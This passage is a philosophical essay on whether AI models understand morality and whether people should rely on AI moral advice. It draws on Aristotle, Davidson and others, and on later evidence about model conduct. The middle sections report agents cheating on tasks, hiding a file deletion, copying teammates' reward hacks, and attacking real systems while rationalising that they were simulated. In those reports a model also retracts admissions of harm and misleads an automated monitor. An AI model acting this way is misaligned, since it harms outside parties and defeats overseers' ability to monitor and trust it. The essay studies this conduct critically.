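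Lazar similarly distinguishes the analytical ability to recognise and understand reasons from the practical disposition to act on them. He thinks either can exist without the other, and remarks that people who want to behave better don't usually see a PhD in moral philosophy as the quickest way to do it. His group has mostly studied the analytical ability.

In VI.12, Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to find and take the steps that lead to a goal, whatever it is. Cleverness is admirable if the goal is noble and mere villainy if it isn't. A nurse who wants a quiet night may reason faultlessly about which lie will stop the man's questions, and remember to warn the day nurse to keep up the story. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but it also requires the right goal, which Aristotle thinks comes from good character.

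Aristotle concludes in VI.13 that nobody can be practically wise without being good, or fully good without being practically wise. A person with kind impulses but no wisdom is like a strong man who can't see, and who falls harder because he is strong. He also says that anyone with practical wisdom has all the virtues. That is hard to believe, since a nurse can be brave and honest but unfair when deciding who works at Christmas.

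Aristotle claims that vice distorts people's view of what is worth pursuing. That claim could turn out to be false, so he is doing more than reserving the word "wisdom" for people who behave well. If he is right, a nurse who can't face the man's disappointment will tend to find reasons why the lie is kind. Her bad conduct would then be evidence about her judgment as well as her motives.

### Reciting the right words

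Most people who act badly seem to know better. Socrates argued that nobody acts against what they know to be best. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says this view plainly conflicts with how people behave, but he concedes a good deal to Socrates in his own explanation (VII.3).

Aristotle points out that people can have knowledge without using it. Someone may know that dry food is good for people and which kinds of food are dry, but not know, or not bring to mind, that the food in front of them is one of those kinds. Anger and appetite can also put people in a state like sleep, madness or drunkenness. They may still say the right things, but that doesn't show they are using their knowledge, since a drunk can recite the verses of Empedocles. Beginners can also string together a subject's phrases without yet knowing the subject, because knowledge takes time to become part of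 a person. So someone who says "I shouldn't be doing this" while doing it may be speaking as an actor does.

Suppose the nurse is near the end of a double shift. She believes that nobody should lie to a dying patient, but when he asks about his son, she falsely answers yes. On Aristotle's account, she still holds the general belief but no longer fully recognizes that her answer is such a lie, perhaps because she thinks of it as reassurance. He compares a person like her to a city that passes good laws but never applies them, and a vicious person to a city that applies bad laws.

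Many philosophers think Aristotle leaves out the person who sees everything clearly and still does the wrong thing. Donald Davidson argued in 1970 that this is possible, and that it needn't involve strong passion. In his example, a man in bed remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He decides that, all things considered, it would be better to stay in bed, but he gets up and brushes them anyway. The example is relevant to machines because it suggests that habit could lead a being with no appetites to act against its judgment.

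### The amoralist

The nurse on the double shift probably feels bad afterwards. An amoralist would agree that the lie was wrong and ask why she should care. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person is possible. Motivational internalists hold that a sincere moral judgment always brings some motivation to act on it. This differs from the internalism about reasons that Kahane attacks. Hume's argument about reason and motivation also seems to assume motivational internalism. Externalists hold that the motivation comes from a separate desire, which a person could lack. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, philosophers split almost evenly between the two views.

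In the 1980s, David Brink defended externalism by arguing that we seem able to imagine the amoralist, so the link between judgment and motivation can't be necessary. R. M. Hare had already suggested a reply, that such a person uses "wrong" as if in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. Levy makes much the same objection to the study in which prisoners sorted misdeeds. But externalists can fairly ask what evidence Hare has that the amoralist means something different, besides her lack of motivation.

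Michael Smith gave internalists a better argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Suppose the nurse has thought comforting lies were kind, and a colleague persuades her that they are wrong. If she is a good person, she stops telling them. Externalists have to say that she has a general desire to do whatever is right, and that this gives her a new desire to be honest with this man. Smith thinks good people care about the man himself, and that caring only about doing right is a kind of fetish. Externalists reply that a good person can care about both. This seems correct, since a nurse who doesn't know whether the lie is wrong needs some reason to find out.

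Depression is a problem for the simplest kind of internalism. Someone who has spent years helping others may become depressed and still believe that she ought to help, but have no desire to. Smith allows for this by saying that a person who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational.

The dispute affects what we can infer about a model that argues well but acts badly. Externalists can say that it understands morality but doesn't care, so they need evidence of its understanding other than its conduct. They can't treat good conduct as proof of understanding either. Internalists may say that it never made a moral judgment, but even on their view bad conduct alone doesn't prove this, because a stronger motive can override a moral one. They would have to show that the model's verdict made no difference to what it did, even when acting well had no downside for it.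 Smith's version of internalism allows that the model judges sincerely but is irrational.

### Standing behind a judgment

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, thinks machines lack something more basic than motivation. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he draws on Raimond Gaita's work to argue that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not just for anyone in the same situation. The nurse can hand her tax return to someone better at tax. She can ask a colleague what to say to the man, but she can't hand over the decision in the same way, because she is the one who will have lied to him.

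Sparrow also argues that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. If a chaplain who never made peace with his own father tells the man there is still time to write a letter, his words have more force than the same words from a trainee on her first day. A machine has not lived such a life, so Sparrow thinks engineers could at best build a shallow imitation of ethics.

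Part of this concerns authority rather than understanding. The trainee may have exactly the right reason, and the man might do well to listen to her. But Sparrow seems right that sincerely calling the lie wrong involves some commitment to not telling it and to answering for it afterwards. A machine could be committed to not telling the lie only if something moved it to act on its judgments.

Semler argues that desires could motivate action without any feeling. She is replying to Véliz, but her argument also bears on Sparrow's. In her example, Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, because she wants to share what she knows. None of these desires has to feel like anything. If Thea is pleased when she gets the marker, her pleasure results from satisfying the desire and is not the desire itself. Semler adds that most philosophers already reject the idea that people do everything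 for their own pleasure. A being without feelings could want others to do well, and might even have more desires about others than about itself, since it wouldn't enjoy satisfying the selfish ones.

The point about pleasure proves less than Semler needs. People who help a friend for the friend's sake aren't aiming at a feeling, but they might still be unable to act without feelings. Thea has feelings too, so her case doesn't show what would move a being that never had them. Semler has stronger support in the view that a desire is whatever combines with belief to produce action. On that view, researchers can look for a model's desires by checking whether it keeps working towards other people's good when circumstances change. Such evidence wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, because a model could want the man to die at peace and still be incapable of remorse if it failed him. But remorse comes after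 the lie, and a being that wanted the right things might not lie in the first place.

### How often models cheat

The best comparison of models' conduct is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan gives AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) ordinary jobs in 25 scenarios and records the share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

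Among the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent. A Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), gives 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 per cent, but an error of that size could not account for the difference between the best and worst models.

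Gray Swan's measure covers only what agents do, so it doesn't show whether the models that cheated could have explained why cheating was wrong. They very probably could have, since even small models list most of the considerations that philosophers do. A low score doesn't show good character either, because a model that never departed from its instructions would also score low, even if following them meant keeping the dying man's son out until morning.

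The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) more directly compared what models do with what they say, using tests in which models try to break into simulated computer systems within set rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to break the rules at least sometimes. When the researchers asked the models about it afterwards, they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Some said it was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. In other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether a step would be cheating, and then took it. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others, so AISI thinks the details of training matter a good deal.

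Other agents' behaviour can affect what an agent does even more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, so a belief that cheating was permitted probably doesn't fully explain the result. On a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't. Whatever understanding the agents had of why cheating is wrong probably wasn't controlling what they did, since one example is unlikely to have removed it.

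### Explaining the evidence away

In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. If the models sincerely and reasonably believed what they were told, they were like a pilot who crashes a real plane that she thinks is a flight simulator. Anthropic had leaned towards this explanation in July, but it later concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards believing they were in a simulation.

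The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. When researchers showed each piece of evidence separately to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in about 1 per cent of its steps. At one point it reasoned that the harmful act it was planning would not be acceptable on the real internet, then decided that it was probably in a simulation. This closely resembles Aristotle's weak-willed person, who still knows the general truth but fails to recognise how it applies to the particular case.

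The researchers then reran the model from just before it committed to the plan. Stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model said the target was or might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still took steps outside the test in about 45 per cent of runs. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was real stopped it from carrying out the original plan, and in 22 per cent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The statement did not instruct the model to stop, so the difference between real and simulated harm seems to have worked as a reason for it, but only when it had no doubt that the target was real.

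A reminder to leave outside systems alone was less effective. The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own activity gave it a kind of momentum, which may make the case similar to that of Davidson's man with the toothbrush.

When the model admitted that it might be doing real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or cut back in 7 per cent. It was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when the researchers described their question as a private note. Its reasoning also misled one of the company's automated monitors into accepting that the systems were simulated.

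Aristotle didn't think ignorance always excuses people. In Nicomachean Ethics III.5, he mentions that lawmakers doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, because the offender could have avoided getting drunk. A model that misreads its situation because a correct reading would mean ending the task has a similarly poor excuse, if it makes sense to blame a model at all.

The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It continued the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real, reached the wrong answer, and stopped its attack when it discovered the mistake. But it continued in most reruns, so it may have stopped partly by luck.

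### Four explanations

Good arguments and bad conduct could come together for at least four reasons, which predict different things about what would improve the conduct.

| Explanation | What should improve the conduct | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no real understanding | Familiar cues, whether or not they are relevant | Mythos 5 stopped when it learned a morally relevant fact, which counts against this explanation in its case |
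| It understands but has no motive to act well | Rewards or supervision, but not facts about who would suffer | Some models considered whether a step was cheating and took it anyway, but a weak motive would also explain this |
| Training has given it conflicting aims | Changing what training rewards | Anthropic found that more training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning, but found no single cause of the bias |
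| It has mistaken its circumstances | Correct information | This fits Opus 4.7 well, and Mythos 5 only in part |

The facsimile problem makes it hard to rule out that a model lacks real understanding. A model might have learned to write disapprovingly about an act and separately learned when to stop doing it. Researchers could test whether the two are connected by changing the model's verdict in one kind of case and checking whether its conduct changes in new ones. In Smith's example, the good nurse stops lying as soon as she becomes convinced that lying is wrong. If a model's conduct reliably followed changes in its verdicts in this way, the verdicts would have some influence on what it does.

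They could also ask a fresh copy of the model to judge the same act when another agent does it. If the copy condemns the act, the original probably didn't do it out of general ignorance of morality. It may have lacked a motive to act morally, misread its situation or talked itself into the act. Anthropic mentions a case of this sort, in which Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical.

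Researchers could test whether a motive is missing or only weak by making good conduct easier, for example by offering an honest way to finish the task. An agent that cared even slightly about honesty should then choose the honest way, while an amoralist would be indifferent. To test for conflicting training, they would need copies of one model that differed only in whether training had rewarded finishing tasks by any available means. Models from different companies differ in too many other ways to be used for this test.

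It is difficult to test whether a model is mistaken about its circumstances, because researchers can't responsibly let it attack real companies and have to use simulations. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent of runs, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

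Aristotle suggests one more way to tell weakness from indifference. He says that weak-willed people regret what they do and can be cured, while people who act badly by choice have no regrets. A model's apology is poor evidence of regret, because training can produce apologies. But researchers could ask the model before a task whether it wants a restriction that would stop it from cheating. A weak-willed agent that knew its own habits would have a reason to accept the restriction, even if it made the task harder to finish.

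## Whether to rely on moral advice from AI

Suppose a nurse is caring for a dying man at three in the morning and has nobody senior to ask. She describes the case to a language model on her phone, and the advice she gets is not to lie to him. This is good advice, and models often give good advice about written cases, but nobody knows how far the model understands its own reasons. Whether she should rely on it anyway is a new version of an older question about relying on other people for moral advice.

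### Taking a moral verdict on trust

If a pharmacist tells a nurse that two drugs are safe together, nobody will fault her for believing it without knowing any chemistry. But many philosophers see a problem if she believes that comforting lies are wrong only because a colleague said so. Gopal Sreenivasan, who defends this kind of moral trust in *A plea for moral deference*, notes that others have called it "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy".

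Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, doubts that relying on moral advice is troubling only because moral experts are hard to identify. He imagines an app called Google Morals that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions, and supposes that its users know it is reliable. Relying on it still seems worse than relying on the map. People feel a similar unease about trusting their former selves on moral questions. If a man with amnesia learns what he once believed his wife's name was, he should believe it again. But if he learns that he once thought abortion was wrong, and can no longer see why, it seems odd for him to adopt that belief, even though he has no reason to suspect his former self of lying.

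On Hills's view, a nurse who simply accepts the model's advice lacks understanding, so she couldn't explain herself to the son and wouldn't know what to tell the woman with the dog.

Howell replies by imagining two people. Urkel has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he asks Google questions such as whether causing needless pain is bad, and works out everything else from the answers. He would do very well on Hills's tests, yet something seems badly wrong with him. Ursula, who is much like Sliwa's Julie, reliably does and feels the right thing but leaves others to explain why it is right. Most people would rather have her than Urkel at their bedside, even though she fails several of the tests.

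Hills's objection also applies less to a language model than to an app that only gives yes-or-no answers. Howell defines deference as letting someone else's opinion sustain a belief, not just prompt it. If the nurse reads in the model's answer that the man is still deciding about his son, and sees for herself why that counts against the lie, she has stopped deferring. But a fluent explanation could leave her feeling that she understands when she doesn't. She can check by putting the phone away and working out what she would say to the woman with the dog.

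Howell himself thinks the problem lies in the character of the person who defers. In a generous person, beliefs, feelings and motives support one another, but a belief taken on trust tends to come without the matching feelings and motives. Someone can learn from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera and still be bored by it. Howell's example is Gary, who wants to do right, doesn't trust his own judgment, and asks Google Morals about everything. Gary's acts show that he wants to get things right, but they don't show honesty or kindness. Howell doesn't conclude that Gary should stop, because deferring is often better than the mistake Gary would otherwise make.

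David Enoch gave what I take to be the most serious reply to views like these in 2014.

Someone who could lower the risk of wronging others by deferring, but refuses because she wants to work the matter out herself, puts her own moral achievement ahead of their interests. Good character also includes knowing one's weaknesses. A nurse who knows she tends to say whatever avoids conflict at the end of a double shift may show honesty by asking for advice.

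How troubling deference is also depends on what she asks. Howell sees little wrong with relying on someone for the facts behind a moral decision, such as whether the man's medication will leave him clear-headed enough to talk to his son. He is more uneasy if she already values both honesty and comfort and asks which matters more tonight. He is most uneasy if she asks whether deceiving people matters at all, because someone who has to ask that lacks more than information.

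### The sayings of experienced people

In *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.11, Aristotle says we should heed the unproved sayings and opinions of experienced, older or practically wise people no less than proofs, because experience has taught them to see correctly. A student nurse could sensibly follow a colleague's advice to sit down before answering a dying man, even if the colleague couldn't say why it helps.

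A language model has trained on an enormous number of such sayings, but that alone doesn't give its advice their authority. Aristotle says to heed experienced people because they can see what a situation calls for, including which saying fits it. Old nurses say that you should never lie to a patient, and also that some patients don't want to know. When a model applies one of these sayings to the dying man, the model, not an experienced nurse, has chosen which one fits.

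The model has also trained on foolish advice, and its developers influence which advice it repeats. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Experienced people didn't all change their minds between those versions, so their experience can't explain the change.

A model's authority therefore has to rest mostly on its own record. Howell points out that a person can test an adviser on moral questions she is sure about, then trust it on the ones where she needs help. This test is less reliable for a model, which may do well on familiar questions because the answers were in its training data. The nurse would learn more by testing it on cases from her own ward that nobody has written about.

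### How people rate the advice

Most studies of AI moral advice have measured what people think of it. Danica Dillion and colleagues published two such studies in 2025. In the first, which involved 501 American adults, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than other people's, though the differences were small, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

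The second study used 50 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. According to Scientific American, 900 people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice as "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than Appiah's. Their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, addressed some weaknesses of this work. They used 20 of Appiah's columns that appeared after GPT-4's release, so the model couldn't have trained on his answers, and gave it one of his replies to imitate so that style would matter less. Besides members of the public, they recruited business students and a panel of academics and clergy. Participants who rated single pieces of advice found Appiah's and GPT-4's about equally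 useful. Those who chose between the two without knowing the source preferred GPT-4's advice 57 per cent of the time. The public chose it in 59.6 per cent of cases, the experts (only 11 people in this comparison) in 55.5 per cent and the students in 51.3 per cent, but only the public's preference was statistically significant.

None of this shows that GPT-4 is an expert. People can tell which advice is right only as well as they can judge the dilemma themselves, and the raters had nothing to lose if the advice was bad. Raters can also mistake good writing for good judgment. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by GPT-4 higher than those by undergraduates. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that GPT-4's style was responsible for the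 higher ratings. Style is a less convincing explanation for the results with Appiah, because he writes well and GPT-4 was imitating his manner.

Someone who reads only one answer also can't tell whether the model would reverse it if the question were reworded, as models did in the experiments by Cheung, Maier and Lieder. Maier told PsyPost that people shouldn't rely uncritically on models' advice, because answers can seem compelling without being sound.

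People seem to trust AI advice more once they have read it. In another experiment by Meincke and colleagues, with 642 people, 72.6 per cent of those who had seen only the dilemmas said they would rather hear from a human expert. When other participants read both the human's and the AI's advice, labelled by source, 53.2 per cent preferred the human's, and without labels 46.3 per cent did. Reading advice before trusting it is sensible, but it is a better test of how persuasive the advice is than of whether it is right.

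### Losing the habit of judging

Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman argued in 2022 that people would lose something by relying on models' judgments, even if those judgments became reliably better than their own. Aristotle held that people become practically wise by making judgments, and that using this wisdom is part of living well. When people hand decisions about hiring, lending or punishment to a machine, they get less practice at judging, and may then judge worse in their private lives too.

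Eisikovits and Feldman compare this with the effect of sentencing rules on Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania. A man who had lost his job robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. Forer sentenced him to 11 months instead of the two-year minimum and let him out to work during the day. After a higher court insisted on the minimum, she imposed it and resigned.

The argument that judging is valuable in itself has limited force when other people suffer from worse judgments. If a machine would sentence more fairly, an innocent or unlucky defendant shouldn't have to spend extra years in prison so that a judge can practise. Eisikovits and Feldman take this objection seriously, and ask only for a public debate about whether fairer results are worth the loss of human practice in judging.

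Their claim that skills will decline is easier to test, at least outside ethics. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish doctors who used AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found a growth fell from 28.4 per cent before they began using it to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the drop, and spotting a growth is very different from deciding what to tell a patient. But Aristotle thought moral judgment depended on practice too, and a nurse has less chance of noticing a decline in hers, because she can't check it against a scan.

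In *Against Moral Deference*, Yang (2026), a philosophy student at Vanderbilt University, replies that people won't hand over their moral decisions to the extent this argument assumes. He argues that even a very advanced machine couldn't be responsible for what it did. Following Aristotle, he thinks responsibility requires awareness of what matters morally in a situation, which requires feelings such as fear and shame. He adds that punishing a machine would be pointless because it wouldn't suffer. He concludes that people remain responsible and so have a strong reason to stay involved. They can consider a machine's advice without deferring to it, let it gather records and precedents, and learn from cases where they disagree with it.

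Yang also argues that a machine would need an accuracy of around 99.99 per cent before people could trust it to decide alone, because a decision can involve several judgments and each one could be wrong. A machine that gets each judgment right 95 per cent of the time has about a 77 per cent chance (0.95⁵) of getting five in a row right, and about a 60 per cent chance of getting ten right. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects one along the way. It also applies to people, so it supports relying on whoever makes fewer mistakes, whether person or machine. A nurse who is right 90 per cent of the time would get all ten right only 35 per cent of the time.

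The weakest step in Yang's argument is from being responsible to staying involved. Yang considers Albert Borgmann's example of a tired person who knows a walk would do him good but stays in his chair, and replies that moral decisions have higher stakes. But responsibility can also encourage deference. If a nurse goes against the recommendation of her hospital's model and things go badly, she will have to explain herself, whereas nobody is likely to ask why she followed it. In experiments for a doctoral dissertation, Wolff had people make moral decisions, gave them advice from an AI or a human, and let them decide again. Advice against their first choice often changed their minds, whichever source it came from, and Wolff concluded that people mostly use such advice as a shortcut. Those participants weren't answerable for real patients, so Yang could still be right about people who are.

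### Advisers that ask questions

Some philosophers would avoid the problem by building advisers that don't give verdicts. In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed a system that would tell people what their own values implied. Howell would still count that as deference, though not the worst kind. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers went further in 2020 with a Socratic assistant, which would question a user's facts, concepts and logic but leave the conclusion to her. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes a similar ideal, a system that helps people reflect and doesn't act as an authority.

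Such an assistant might ask the nurse what the man will do with her answer, and whether she would say the same if his son were listening. If these questions help her work out why the lie is wrong, she has the understanding that Hills thought testimony couldn't provide, and a better chance of handling the next patient alone.

The assistant still influences her, because by asking what the man will do, it has already picked out the fact that matters. A system that asked only how much sleep he needed would lead her towards the lie without recommending it. She may also notice this influence less than she would a verdict. Questions are also of little use in an emergency, and they can help someone with bad values become more consistent without becoming better. They are probably best for practice before or after a shift, when there is time to argue.

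### The Catholic Church on bodies and responsibility

The Catholic Church has taken a position on what machines can understand and who should make decisions. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, describes human intelligence as belonging to a being who is body and soul. It holds that bodily experience, emotion and relationships shape how people understand things, and that people can learn a great deal from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. According to the note, no device that works only with data can match this, and only human beings are truly moral agents.

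People clearly learn from illness, but the way humans come to understand doesn't by itself show that only humans can. The Church's stronger conclusion rests on its view of the human person. A model's better score on a moral test therefore wouldn't refute that conclusion, and people who don't share the Church's view have less reason to accept it.

*Antiqua et Nova* also says that decisions about patients' treatment, and responsibility for them, must stay with human beings. Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), concerns the protection of the human person in the age of AI. In an address to AI researchers on 30 October 2026, published by the Vatican as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, he warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia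 artificial* (2026) reports that he also called for human control over decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. The Associated Press reported him as saying that the most urgent challenge was to identify international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice.

Someone could accept these points about responsibility and reject everything the Church says about bodies. Suppose a future model understood the dying man's situation better than any nurse. The son would still need someone who could explain what happened, apologise, and lose her job if she had been reckless. Thousands of hospitals might use the same model, so one mistake could harm far more patients than one nurse's could. And if the law treated the model as a person, the company that built it might try to shift the blame onto it. These reasons would hold even if the model understood everything about the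 case. In hospitals already, an ethicist may understand a case better than the nurse does, but the nurse still answers for what she tells the patient.

A machine's lack of understanding also does not show that it should never decide anything. An automatic defibrillator analyses a patient's heartbeat and decides whether to give a shock, but nobody thinks it understands why a life is worth saving. People rely on it because others have tested it and are accountable if it fails.

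The practical reasons for keeping people responsible could weaken, though. If institutions learned to check models thoroughly and compensate anyone the models harmed, there would be less need for a person to approve each decision. The Church's objection to machines as moral agents wouldn't weaken in the same way, however well the machines performed, because it depends on what a human being is.
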